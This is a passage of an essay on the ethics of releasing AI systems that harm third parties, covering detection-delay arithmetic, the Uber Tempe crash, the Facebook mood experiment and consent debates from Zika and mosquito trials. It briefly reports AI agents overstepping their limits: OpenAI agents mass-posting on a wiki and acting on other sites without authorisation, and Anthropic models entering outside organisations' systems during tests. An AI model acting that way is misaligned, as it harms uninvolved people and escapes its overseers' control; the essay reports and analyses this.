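### Damage to what people share

Unlike in the cases so far, nobody could list the victims of damage to trust in images, even in principle. If anyone can make a convincing photograph of anything, a genuine photograph becomes weaker evidence. This harms a tenant with a picture of a damp wall or a driver with a picture of a collision, even if they have never used an image generator, and no particular fake is to blame.

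The same output can do both kinds of harm. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real people. These images hurt the people they depicted and gave everyone else another reason to doubt what they see.

A smaller example is DSEwiki, a website for German software developers that had been dormant for years. In early September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the direct harm may have been small. But open wikis depend on strangers posting in good faith, and if the owners of busier sites respond to such episodes by shutting strangers out, people who wanted to contribute will lose the chance. OpenAI now calls unwanted posting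 of this kind "agent spam".

This kind of harm is hard to count per use or to trace to one developer. Developers also get no clear signal to act on, because nobody reports that photographs have become slightly less convincing. The calculation below leaves this harm out, so it will understate the harm from any system that damages shared goods.

### A death on a public road

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car with a driving system that was still under development.

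*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, is the official account of the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator Uber employed to sit in the car and take over if necessary was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It named Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

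Herzberg was clearly a third party, and the philosophers Millar and Heppner (2023) make her death their first case in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*. They call people in her position "indirect users", though she was not using the car. One of their proposals, adapted from medical research, is that a test should leave existing safeguards in place. Uber's test did not. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

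In the 2026 tests, the developers similarly turned off a protection for the sake of the test, and outsiders were the ones who needed it.

People found out about Herzberg's case more quickly than the others. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, and investigators found that no state body had gathered safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Yet someone called emergency services within about two minutes of the crash, and eight days later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's testing. People will notice a death on the road even when nobody is monitoring the company, but they are much less likely to notice a stolen password or find out that a chatbot wrote the email that tricked them.

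### How many harms come first

Suppose each harm of a certain kind has a probability *d* of coming to the developer's attention, and the developer acts after noticing *k* cases. It takes 1/*d* harms on average to get one noticed case, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a four. So on average, *k*/*d* harms will have occurred by the time the developer acts.

If the developer waits for three cases, to be sure it isn't reacting to a fluke, and one harm in twenty gets noticed, then *k* is 3, *d* is 0.05 and the expected number of harms is 60. The actual number could be much lower or higher, with about a 6% chance that it will exceed 120.

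Under the formula, the average number of victims before the developer acts does not depend on how often the harm occurs. It is 60 whether the harm happens once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. A rarer harm takes longer to reach that number, and the developer may retire the product first, but a company cannot argue that a harm is so rare that it will catch the problem after only a case or two.

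The rate does matter once the developer decides to act, because the harm continues until the repair is finished. If the harm occurs at a rate of *r* per use, people use the system *u* times a day, and the repair takes *t* days, the expected total is *k*/*d* + *r* × *u* × *t*. The table shows this total for a harm that occurs once in a million uses and takes ten days to fix.

| Uses per day | Share of harms noticed (*d*) | Harms before the developer acts | Time until then | Harms during the fix | Total |
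|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.05 | 60 | 0.6 days | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 6 | 0.06 days | 1,000 | 1,006 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 60 | 60 days | 10 | 70 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 6 | 6 days | 10 | 16 |

With *d* at 0.05, the large release harms 1,060 people and the small one 70. The system is equally dangerous in both cases, and the developer is equally alert. Nearly the whole difference comes from the ten days of repair, when the large release harms 100 people a day and the small one harms one person a day. (The large release also serves a hundred times as many users each day, and a full comparison would have to count what they gain.)

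Raising *d* from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the developer ten times as likely to hear about each harm. This cuts the total number of harms by more than three quarters for the small release, from 70 to 16, but by only 5% for the large release, where the total depends mainly on how fast the developer fixes the problem. A developer with 100 million uses a day would do better to shorten the repair, since fixing the problem in one day instead of ten would reduce the total from 1,060 to 160 with no improvement in detection. OpenAI could start withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days only because it had an old version to go back to. If a company lets anyone download a model, the repair period may never end, because the company cannot take back the copies.

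This is a good argument for starting small, and so for the cautious kind of iterative deployment that OpenAI practised with GPT-3. But a small release still harms the first 60 people. It does so over two months, which helps only if the company is prepared to wait that long. Suppose the company runs the small release for 30 days and then expands to 100 million uses a day unless it has noticed at least three cases. On average it would have noticed one or two by then, and there is about an 81% chance that it would have noticed fewer than three and would expand on schedule without having recognised the problem.

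### What a clean record can exclude

A company might reply that it would never expand a product that had shown any sign of trouble. The strength of that reply depends on how much a clean record proves. If a harm occurs with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* uses in a row without it is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

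A trial of 30,000 uses with no harms rules out only harm rates above 1 in 10,000. That would be a large trial by the standards of medicine, but at 100 million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 10,000 harms a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need three million uses without harm.

Those figures also assume that the company would notice every harm. If it notices only 1 in 20, then after 30,000 uses with no harm noticed, it can rule out only harm rates above 1 in 500. It would need 60 million such uses to rule out rates above 1 in a million.

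The NTSB's figures on Herzberg's death give an example. Before that night, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Across all of Uber's test locations, they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents, in most of which another vehicle hit the test car, but they had not killed a pedestrian. By the rule of three, the 50,000 trips ruled out a rate above about one death in 16,700 trips. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of the road where Herzberg died. If all of them had killed pedestrians at the highest rate that the test record allowed, about one person a day would have died there. In the previous ten years, no pedestrian had been recorded as injured or killed on that stretch. The 50,000 trips therefore came nowhere near to showing that the cars were as safe as ordinary traffic. Even this calculation is generous to the cars, because the rule treats the trips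 as repetitions of the same test, and developers keep changing their software.

Searching records afterwards can also miss rare incidents. In Anthropic's first review, staff found six test runs out of 141,006 in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. If they had instead read 30,000 of those records at random, they would have had about a one in four chance of missing all six.

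### How likely people are to notice

The value of 0.05 for *d* is only an illustration. The real figure must vary a great deal from one harm to another, because a harm counts as noticed only if the victim realises that something is wrong, suspects an AI system, works out whose it was, and tells someone who passes the information on. If each of those four steps had an independent 50% chance of happening, the developer would hear about one harm in sixteen.

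In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations that its models had entered, and neither had noticed. Two cases are weak evidence, because the true detection rate could still be as high as about 78% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Hugging Face did notice, and it published its findings five days before OpenAI came forward. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and it investigated the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. A church or a small clinic probably couldn't do that.

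Sometimes outsiders, rather than the victims, notice the harm. Independent researchers identified at least 12 more websites where OpenAI's agents had apparently taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). They found these sites because the agents had left messages on public pages, which someone who reads a stranger's medical records does not do.

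A developer can also find harms by searching for them, which is how Anthropic found its four incidents. The first search left out a set of test records and so missed the January incident, which staff came across in August while preparing material for an outside reviewer. They then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is the best detection effort in any of these cases, and it worked because the company had a complete record of what its models had done. Such a record would help less with the extortion of a hospital, where much of the harm happens after the criminal has closed the program.

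The search also shows that incidents can go unnoticed for months. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents took place in April and came to light in late July, and the fourth went undiscovered for about seven months. The table assumes that the developer learns of a harm immediately. A delay in learning of a harm adds as many harms as an equal delay in fixing it, so at 100 harms a day, a 90-day lag would add another 9,000 to the total.

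The most important assumption is that people notice each harm independently of the others. This was probably false in the extortion campaign, which made detection easier. One criminal was behind all 17 attacks, so tracing any of them to his account could have exposed the rest. If each attack had a 5% chance of being traced to him, the chance of tracing at least one was 58%.

More often, the dependence probably makes things worse. Harms of the same kind tend to escape notice for the same reason, so if nobody spots the first victim, nobody is likely to spot the fiftieth. Suppose a developer does not know whether a new harm is fairly visible, with a *d* of 0.09, or well hidden, with a *d* of 0.01. If the two are equally likely, the average *d* is still 0.05. But a developer that waits for three cases should now expect about 167 harms instead of 60, because a well-hidden harm would occur an average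 of 300 times before the developer acted. If there is any chance that a harm is of a kind nobody would ever notice, the expected number has no upper limit.

The calculation also assumes that a developer acts on what its staff know and tells the people affected. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not disclose the episode and has promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Whether or not the delay did further damage in that case, people who could be harmed next get no warning when staff notice a harm but do not pass it on.

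## What users consent to, and who could consent for everyone else

Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms, so a defender of iterative deployment can say that users have consented, but third parties have accepted no terms. Whether a company owes them a say is a moral question, but a right to consent would do them little good if no company could honour it.

### What users agree to

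*Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's online edition of the 1979 text, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should tell subjects a study's purpose, procedures, risks and expected benefits, and that they may ask questions and withdraw at any time. The Belmont commission thought that volunteers might want to know considerably more than patients, who need the treatment. Researchers also have to make sure that subjects understand the information, taking more care as the risks become more serious, and they may not use threats or excessive rewards to obtain agreement.

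Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in May, the company may use personal data to "improve and develop our Services and conduct research". Users have some real control over their data, since they can stop OpenAI from training models on their conversations and can delete those conversations, but the policy lists no way to decline product tests. It also falls well short of the Belmont standard for information, because it doesn't describe any particular study or the risks of taking part in one. The policy covers only what happens to the things people type. The users who received the flattering version of GPT-4o in an A/B test needed information about the model, which nobody would look for in a privacy policy.

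The evidence of comprehension is weaker, since clicking to accept terms doesn't show that a user understood them. Consent is more clearly voluntary, because nobody forces people to open an account and rival products exist. But the policy does not cover content that OpenAI handles for business customers, who have their own agreements with the company. An employee whose firm adopts ChatGPT may therefore be working under terms that only the employer accepted.

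Users can also leave. OpenAI promises to remove deleted data within 30 days, unless it needs to keep the data for legal or safety reasons or has already separated it from the user's identity. A former user can still receive machine-written scams, but as a third party rather than as a user.

Accepting the terms is a reasonable way to agree to a service, and perhaps to a test of button colours, but it is not informed consent to anything much riskier. Some people in the industry hold a stricter view. McKee (2023), writing at Google DeepMind, argued in *Human Participants in AI Research* that people should be able to choose whether and how to engage with AI systems, both in the laboratory and in the real world. Academic practice fell well short of this standard. Of the papers at two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 that collected data from people, only 17.5% reported obtaining consent.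 McKee used a language model to read the papers, and some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it, but psychologists normally report it.

### Facebook's experiment on moods

Facebook's emotional-contagion study shows how far a company can stretch a data policy. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. One experiment hid some posts with positive words, and a parallel experiment hid some with negative words. Each time a user opened the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. The posts stayed visible on friends' own pages. Control groups had a comparable share of posts hidden at random.

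The software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effects were between 0.001 and 0.02 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Adam Kramer, the Facebook data scientist behind the study, described the impact as the minimum that statistics could detect, according to *Have you read Facebook's Terms of Service?* (Shalby, 2014). That fairly describes the average, but an average over roughly 155,000 people per group can hide a larger effect on a few of them, such as users who were already depressed. Counting words is also a crude way to measure how people feel.

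Kramer and two co-authors published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014. They wrote that every user had accepted Facebook's data policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". This does not meet the Belmont standard, because users did not know there was a study and so could neither weigh its risks nor leave it. The study also changed what users saw, while the policy covered what Facebook did with their information. Shalby reports that Facebook added the word "research" to the policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

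The Independent's *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* reports that Facebook called it "complete fiction" to suggest it had done research without permission. Facebook argued that companies use customers' information to improve their services whether or not their policies contain the word "research". That defence suits an internal product test better than a published finding about emotions.

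According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account of the affair, critics objected mainly to the lack of any consent beyond the standard terms and the lack of meaningful outside review. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded in July with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, explaining that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The review board at Cornell University, where the co-authors had worked, decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

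A review board might well have allowed Facebook's study. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions on which US boards may waive consent: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and the researchers inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate. Facebook could have made a case for most of these conditions, since people who know that someone is manipulating their feed will not react naturally. But it could easily have told the subjects the following week, and they instead found out from the news more than two years later.

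Sen and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers at the University of Zurich released AI bots into a Reddit debating forum. The bots posted about 1,700 comments, some while posing as rape survivors or therapists, and nobody on the forum knew they were bots. The people who argued with them had accepted Reddit's terms but had not agreed to talk to a machine.

Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* on a 2024 survey of attitudes to experiments on social media. Nearly 40% of users said they valued transparency most, more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research and the impact of the intervention. Many also found it ethically troubling for researchers to deploy bots or send private messages. Most users still put something other than transparency first, and wanting to know about an experiment is different from wanting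 a veto over it. But a company could meet much of the demand for transparency by announcing its tests.

### Why a company cannot ask everyone

Mary Gray, who works in both academic and industry research, connects the Facebook study to generative AI. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she writes that researchers have probably "opted in" even people who never use AI tools. She cites ASL Citizen as an example of better practice. Its makers collected about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language with each signer's consent and let signers withdraw their videos. But a system trained on the videos will also affect many signers who never recorded one.

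In a footnote, the Belmont commission declined to set any policy on social experimentation because the problems it raises might differ substantially from those of medical research. The commission suggested that a successor take up the question.

Van de Poel thinks individual consent doesn't work for new technologies, first because nobody can identify all the people a technology will affect. The victims of a chatbot-written scam, for example, can't be identified until the scammer has chosen them. Even when a company has the details of people who don't use its products, someone else may have agreed to share them. If a ChatGPT user chooses to connect a phone's address book, OpenAI uploads the contacts, including people who have never had an account, and checks which of them use its services.

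Even if the company could find everyone, asking for their consent would raise a problem that van de Poel takes from Hansson. When a risk is shared, requiring consent gives each person a veto, however large the benefit to everybody else. A researcher running a drug trial can simply leave out anyone who refuses. But a nuclear meltdown would endanger the whole neighbourhood, so the only way to respect one neighbour's refusal is not to run the plant. Large groups are also very unlikely to agree unanimously. If each person has a 97% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, then 100 people will all agree about 5% of the time, and 1,000 people practically never.

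Vetoes can also conflict. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, imagines someone deciding whether to go out for a drive. Driving slightly raises the risk to pedestrians, while staying at home slightly raises the risk that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian refuses the first risk and the neighbour refuses the second, the person may neither drive nor stay at home. An AI system that finds security holes could produce the same deadlock if the people attackers might target refused its release and the people it would protect refused its delay.

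Finally, a company cannot disclose risks that it doesn't know about, and it releases systems partly to discover them. Still, the Belmont commission expected some volunteers to accept procedures that researchers did not fully understand, as long as the volunteers knew this. A company could likewise admit that it does not know how people will misuse a model, and a person could accept that or refuse. But someone who accepts the unknown effects of a general-purpose AI system could be agreeing to almost anything, whereas a volunteer for a new drug knows that the risk is to their own body.

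People can disagree even about what a company should ask them to consent to. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that most patients share medicine's aim of restoring health, so a doctor can simply ask whether they accept the risks. With technology, people often dispute the aim. Opponents of 3G phone masts complained that these were "games-antennas for addicted consumers", and a consent form about radiation would not have addressed that complaint. Experts also disagree more about the risks of a technology than about those of a medical treatment, because a technology's risks depend on how people will use it. Asveld concludes that technology needs a wider debate than medicine, but that no individual's answer should be decisive.

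### Asking a smaller group

Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as a social experiment in their textbook for engineers, proposed a way round these problems. A company would publish the information a rational person would need, in a form people could understand. A group representing many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk would then consent on their behalf.

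Van de Poel objects that the proposal to let a group consent for everyone else leaves open whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member has a veto again. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented, and it is doubtful whether this is still informed consent. The requirement of similar exposure is also hard to meet for AI, because a new model may threaten an illustrator's income, a hospital's computers and a pensioner's savings, and no one group resembles all three.

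Proxies make more sense where a release or test affects a community that already has recognised representatives. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch it. They could have asked a few senior maintainers for consent without warning the reviewers. The researchers in the Zurich study could likewise have asked the Reddit forum's moderators.

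Mosquito researchers have gone further in asking whole communities for agreement. Scientists hope to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria with gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population. Released mosquitoes do not stay on the land of people who have consented. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, looks for precedents for such trials. In its 2014 guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, the World Health Organization concluded that merely living near a release does not make someone a research subject whose individual consent is necessary. But in addition to government permission, it called for "community authorization", which gives residents ways to grant or withhold agreement.

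Researchers in Cairns, Australia, set the most careful precedent when they released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that hinders the spread of dengue. They spent two years holding interviews, focus groups and surveys, ran extra safety experiments in response to residents' worries, and then asked every household in the release areas for written consent. About 97% of residents agreed. Where a household refused, the researchers also skipped the adjacent properties and offered them traps. This gave a refusal some effect, though it did not remove the tension between the wishes of the few who refused and those of everyone else.

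Researchers elsewhere asked for less. On Tri Nguyen Island in Vietnam, they sought consent from one representative of each household, and over 95% agreed. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, after winning community support, they released mosquitoes in public areas without asking the households nearby. In rural Pakistan, village elders gave permission for a trial in which teams sprayed insecticide in every home in the treated areas. Singh accepts that the elders' permission could substitute for individual consent if combined with proper community engagement. But elders may not speak for everyone in a village, and a resident who objected had practically no way to avoid the spray.

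An AI company could copy the two years of listening more easily than the arrangement for people who refuse. Researchers in Cairns could skip a garden and the ones next to it, but a company cannot stop its users from emailing someone who has refused. Two years would also be a long time to consult before each release, since a developer may release several models in that period. The developer could instead ask the community about a kind of system, such as agents that act on the open internet, and ask again when the kind changed.

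### Whether researchers need a community's permission

Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, rejects the idea that community consent should be required, but first gives the best case for it. Researchers sometimes deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease. The volunteers can refuse, but the disease might spread to bystanders, who are not asked, and US regulations set no specific limit on the risk to them. Bystanders matter as much as volunteers, so it seems odd to protect them less. A commissioned report on proposed Zika studies required the risk to bystanders to be close to zero because they could not consent. Another solution would be to ask the community for consent.

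Seeking permission from the community would at least avoid giving each individual a veto. A pedestrian cannot forbid a particular motorist to drive past, but it seems right that the community decides how people may drive. Steel accepts this but denies that researchers must therefore run their own consent process. Steel argues that a democratic community gives its permission through the law, so researchers who obey the law already have it.

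Steel also doubts that anyone can say which community should decide. One French trial tested an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. Gay men outside the trial had a stake in it, since it might affect infection rates and sexual norms among them. But antibiotic resistance could spread to anyone who is sexually active, so the same reasoning gives much of France a stake too. With a general-purpose AI system, it is even harder to say where the affected community ends.

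### Consultation and guesswork

US regulators allow some emergency studies, such as trials on unconscious patients whose lives are in danger, to proceed without individual consent if researchers consult the community beforehand. Steel notes that the Food and Drug Administration expects researchers to inform the community and consider its views but does not require them to follow those views, so the community gives advice rather than consent. The case for skipping consent also depends on the fact that the patient may benefit from the treatment and cannot be asked in time. Neither is true of the recipient of a scam email, who is conscious and gets nothing from the experiment.

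Consulting people without giving them any power over the decision can also go badly. In the early 2000s, researchers planned trials of an HIV-prevention drug in Cambodia and Cameroon. The Cambodian team held many public meetings, where people demanded insurance that would continue after the trial. The American funder could not commit money that far ahead, and attendees felt stonewalled. Sex workers' organisations and activists protested, false rumours spread, and the authorities in both countries cancelled the trials. A company that invites comment on a release after fixing the date should expect a similar reaction.

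Hypothetical consent is a judgment about what people would have said if someone could have asked them. Steel comes close to this idea when discussing communities their government cannot speak for, such as a persecuted minority in an authoritarian state. Doctors treat an unconscious stranger in the stranger's best interest, and Steel thinks researchers may sometimes treat an unrepresented community in the same way. One example is a study in Burkina Faso of roof coatings that keep houses cool. Hardly anyone thinks people should suffer from heat, and people would die if the work were delayed. But if researchers really don't know whether a fair democratic process would approve their work, Steel counts that strongly against going ahead.

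By that test, hypothetical consent covers some AI systems, perhaps a filter that blocks fraudulent calls, but not the controversial ones. People disagree deeply about whether AI should write their children's essays or do their jobs, so nobody can say with confidence what they would all accept. The company that wants to release the system is a poor judge of what other people would agree to. People in a functioning democracy can also speak for themselves, so it is unclear why anyone should guess what they would accept.

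### Approval by a democratic body

Van de Poel drops the requirement for individual consent and would instead have a democratically legitimate body approve each experiment with a new technology. Steel also relies on democracy but requires only compliance with existing law. They disagree about what it means when a legislature has not addressed a technology.

Steel's main argument against a stricter test is that every real democracy represents some groups badly. If that cancelled its permission for research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes, building rules and food safety. Steel makes an exception for governments that are plainly abusive or indifferent towards a group, but wants to keep it narrow. The law remains the best available answer to who speaks for everyone, because democratic states give the widest range of people a say.

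The argument is strongest for medicine, where legislators and regulators have spent decades deciding what researchers may do to people. A company that releases an unfamiliar AI system may be obeying laws that nobody wrote with such a system in mind. Its compliance shows that no one has forbidden the release, which is weaker than permission. Steel could answer that a legislature is free to do nothing and can add requirements at any time. But a legislature can hardly weigh harms that only the company knows about, and a release in one country also reaches people in others, whose governments may have had no part in the decision.

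Straub proposes citizen juries and community advisory boards, arguing that relying on platforms to regulate themselves is "wishful thinking". Steel thinks a democracy's decisions can be legitimate without such bodies, but accepts that they can improve the quality of the permission it gives, especially where ordinary politics works badly. A jury of people who do not use AI products could therefore be useful even if its verdict were not binding.

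Van de Poel worries more than Steel does about majorities that sacrifice a few people for the common good. He therefore adds safeguards, including a right for those affected to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it. But a right to withdraw brings back the veto problem, because someone can stop using a chatbot on their own but can withdraw from a shared risk only if the experiment ends for everybody. The closest equivalent to withdrawal for third parties is a legislature that can revoke its approval on their behalf, though it could not recall a model that people have already downloaded.

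## Whether third parties must consent to risk

A company that cannot ask everyone for consent may still be wrong to go ahead without it. Premise 4 holds that experiments need consent and review if they put people at more than minimal risk. Bioethicists generally accept this for research subjects but disagree about whether it holds for third parties. Much of their recent debate began with a plan to infect volunteers with the Zika virus.

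### The Zika trials

In 2016 US researchers proposed giving Zika to healthy volunteers to study the infection and test vaccines. Most infected adults have mild symptoms or none, but they can pass the virus on through sex or mosquitoes, and it can severely damage a fetus's brain. A US registry of more than 400 pregnancies in infected women recorded birth defects in 6%, and in 11% when exposure came in the first three months. The volunteers would have stayed in a clinic for about two weeks. Nobody knew how long they would remain infectious after that, with estimates of up to six months.

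Two government research institutes that might have funded a trial infecting volunteers with Zika asked an independent panel for advice. The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), concluded that such a trial could be ethical in principle but that researchers should not run one yet. Volunteers could accept the risk to themselves, but third parties generally "cannot know about, protect themselves from, or consent to risks", so the panel would allow a risk to them only if researchers could reduce it to near zero.

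The panel also pointed out that malaria and dengue trials already posed close to zero risk to third parties, because researchers could isolate volunteers until they tested negative. This argument is weaker, since some researchers' ability to meet a standard doesn't show that all of them must. But the argument that third parties don't know about the risk and haven't consented to it applies almost word for word to people who receive AI-written fraud. They may know that scams exist, but not that last month's model release made the scams they receive more convincing.

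The panel suggested, among other things, enrolling only women, because a man could infect a partner who had never heard of the trial. A woman who enrolled could learn about the danger to a pregnancy and decide for herself. An AI developer can sometimes do something similar by recruiting volunteers as the targets of a persuasive system, so that people who would have been third parties become subjects who can refuse.

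Some researchers thought the panel was too cautious. In the IRB Advisor interview *Researcher*, Anna Durbin, who runs vaccine trials at Johns Hopkins University, said that more than 40,000 travel-related cases of Zika had led to only about 40 known cases of sexual transmission. That is roughly one in a thousand, but it includes only detected transmissions, and many infected people never feel ill.

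Later evidence strengthened the case for a trial. Palacios and Shah, who had both served on the panel, reported in *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* (2019) that infected people now seemed to be infectious for about 30 days. They now thought a trial could have considerable value if researchers had a plan to protect bystanders and an independent body reviewed it. The near-zero limit thus left room for the research, but researchers first had to use safer means, such as growing virus from samples of body fluids, to find out how far the danger extended. An AI developer could also investigate some risks by safer means first, but could hardly do so for misuse by strangers.

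### From near zero to reasonable

The panel had little regulation to guide it. US rules require review boards to consider the fetus when a pregnant woman takes part in research, but they contain no similar provision for a volunteer's sexual partner. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, Seema Shah, the bioethicist who chaired the panel, spoke of "scattered protections" and complained that "no one is on the hook" for the rest. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, a survey of guidelines and scholarship, found that some sources hardly consider bystanders, while others give them more protection than participants.

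Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Contentious risks demand a new approach*, proposed a new kind of review. Agencies that fund research would keep a national list of reviewers and watch for proposals that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, as well as proposals with contentious risks and a social value that depends heavily on circumstances. A small group from the list would then publish an opinion. Nir Eyal and colleagues also preferred a procedure to a fixed threshold, and proposed requiring researchers to declare and justify the risks that a study poses to people outside it.

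Both proposals would make somebody responsible for examining the risk to third parties, though neither settles how much risk is too much. Eyal's would be easier for an AI company to copy, since the company could state publicly with each release whom that release endangers and why the company finds that acceptable. Shah's depends on a funder that can refuse to pay, and a company that funds its releases from sales and investment has no such funder.

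Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist and lawyer who had also served on the Zika panel, later questioned its near-zero limit on risk to bystanders. She made her argument at a 2021 workshop, officially summarised in the US Office for Human Research Protections' *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). Because review boards may waive consent only for minimal-risk studies, the near-zero limit would give bystanders more protection than subjects whom researchers enrol without consent. Fernandez Lynch saw no reason to treat the two groups differently, since neither has consented. On this reasoning, the limit for bystanders should be minimal risk.

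But she also pointed out that outside research, people may impose larger risks than that without asking. Under the law of negligence, someone who injures a stranger despite taking reasonable care has breached no duty and owes no compensation. Whether the care was reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether it could have been done with less risk, and whether the people in danger could have avoided the harm. Which standard should apply to research depends on whether its risks are special. Fernandez Lynch has since tentatively argued that they may not be, and that "reasonable" may be a better limit than "minimal" for both non-consenting subjects and bystanders.

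Fernandez Lynch argues that treating third parties and subjects equally means giving subjects less protection, whereas critics of AI companies tend to assume it means giving third parties more. Her argument also reflects a wider shift. In 2020 a group that included her and Shah published standards for infecting volunteers with the coronavirus. The standards required researchers to minimize the risks to third parties, keep them below an upper limit and ensure they were reasonable relative to the study's social value. These requirements are looser than a rule that the risks be near zero.

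Shah remained more wary of unusual risks, because people do not take precautions against a danger they have no reason to expect. For example, a man who hangs up on strangers asking for his bank details may still send money to a caller who uses AI to imitate his granddaughter's voice.

A reasonableness standard would favour the cautious kind of iterative deployment. A company that first releases a system to a few customers has taken a less risky route, and a company that releases the same system to everybody at once has to explain why it didn't do that. However, Fernandez Lynch conceded that reasonableness is "amorphous" and that courts define it through precedent, which they have had little time to do for AI. The philosopher Jonathan Herington added that third parties differ in their ability to protect themselves. A precaution adequate for a company like Hugging Face may not be adequate for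 a village clinic.

### Subjects, bystanders and side effects

The philosopher Helen Frowe rejects the near-zero limit because it ignores what a trial might achieve. She argues that the permissible risk to bystanders rises with the expected gains, and that researchers may sometimes expose people without their consent to a significant risk of serious harm for the sake of others. In her view, the rule for subjects is stricter because researchers who injure a subject do so in the course of using that person, which is very hard to justify without consent, whereas they injure bystanders only as a side effect.

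*Using, risking, and consent* (Walen 2020) defends a similar contrast. Researchers must normally get a subject's consent before exposing them to substantial risk, because they use the subject as a means to their result. They can more often expose a bystander to a similar risk without consent, because they do not use the bystander in this way.

Suppose researchers need one more volunteer for a Zika trial and infect a woman who has refused. They are using her body to get their result. Now suppose they have enough volunteers, but a woman who lives next to the clinic objects because mosquitoes could carry the virus to her. The trial would go just as well if she lived in another city. If her refusal were binding, she would be deciding what the researchers and their volunteers may do with one another, as well as what happens to her. The first woman needs control only over her own body to stop the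 researchers from using her.

This may not comfort the neighbour much, since a mosquito bite can do her the same harm as an injection. People outside a trial also get neither money nor check-ups, whereas one malaria study paid its subjects $2,300 for about 40 days and monitored them closely. The philosopher Daniel Hausman sees this difference as a reason to protect third parties more strictly than subjects. He contrasts an unknown risk that nobody can escape with one that someone understands, accepts and is partly compensated for.

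Frowe and Walen can accept that the neighbour has a complaint while denying that researchers have used her. But consent does more than prevent people from being used. Shah told the workshop that it also lets people protect their own interests and makes research more transparent. The side-effect argument does not address those purposes. Even if the neighbour has no right to stop the trial, she may want to know about it so that she can buy insect repellent. Similarly, an AI company might owe the public a warning about a new voice-cloning system even if no one has a right to veto it.

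### What a review board could do for third parties

SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that IRBs identify and seek to minimize risks to people who are not subjects. The committee cited the precedent of the Tuskegee study, as a result of which 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren of men in the study had probably caught syphilis. The government began paying these relatives reparations in 1975.

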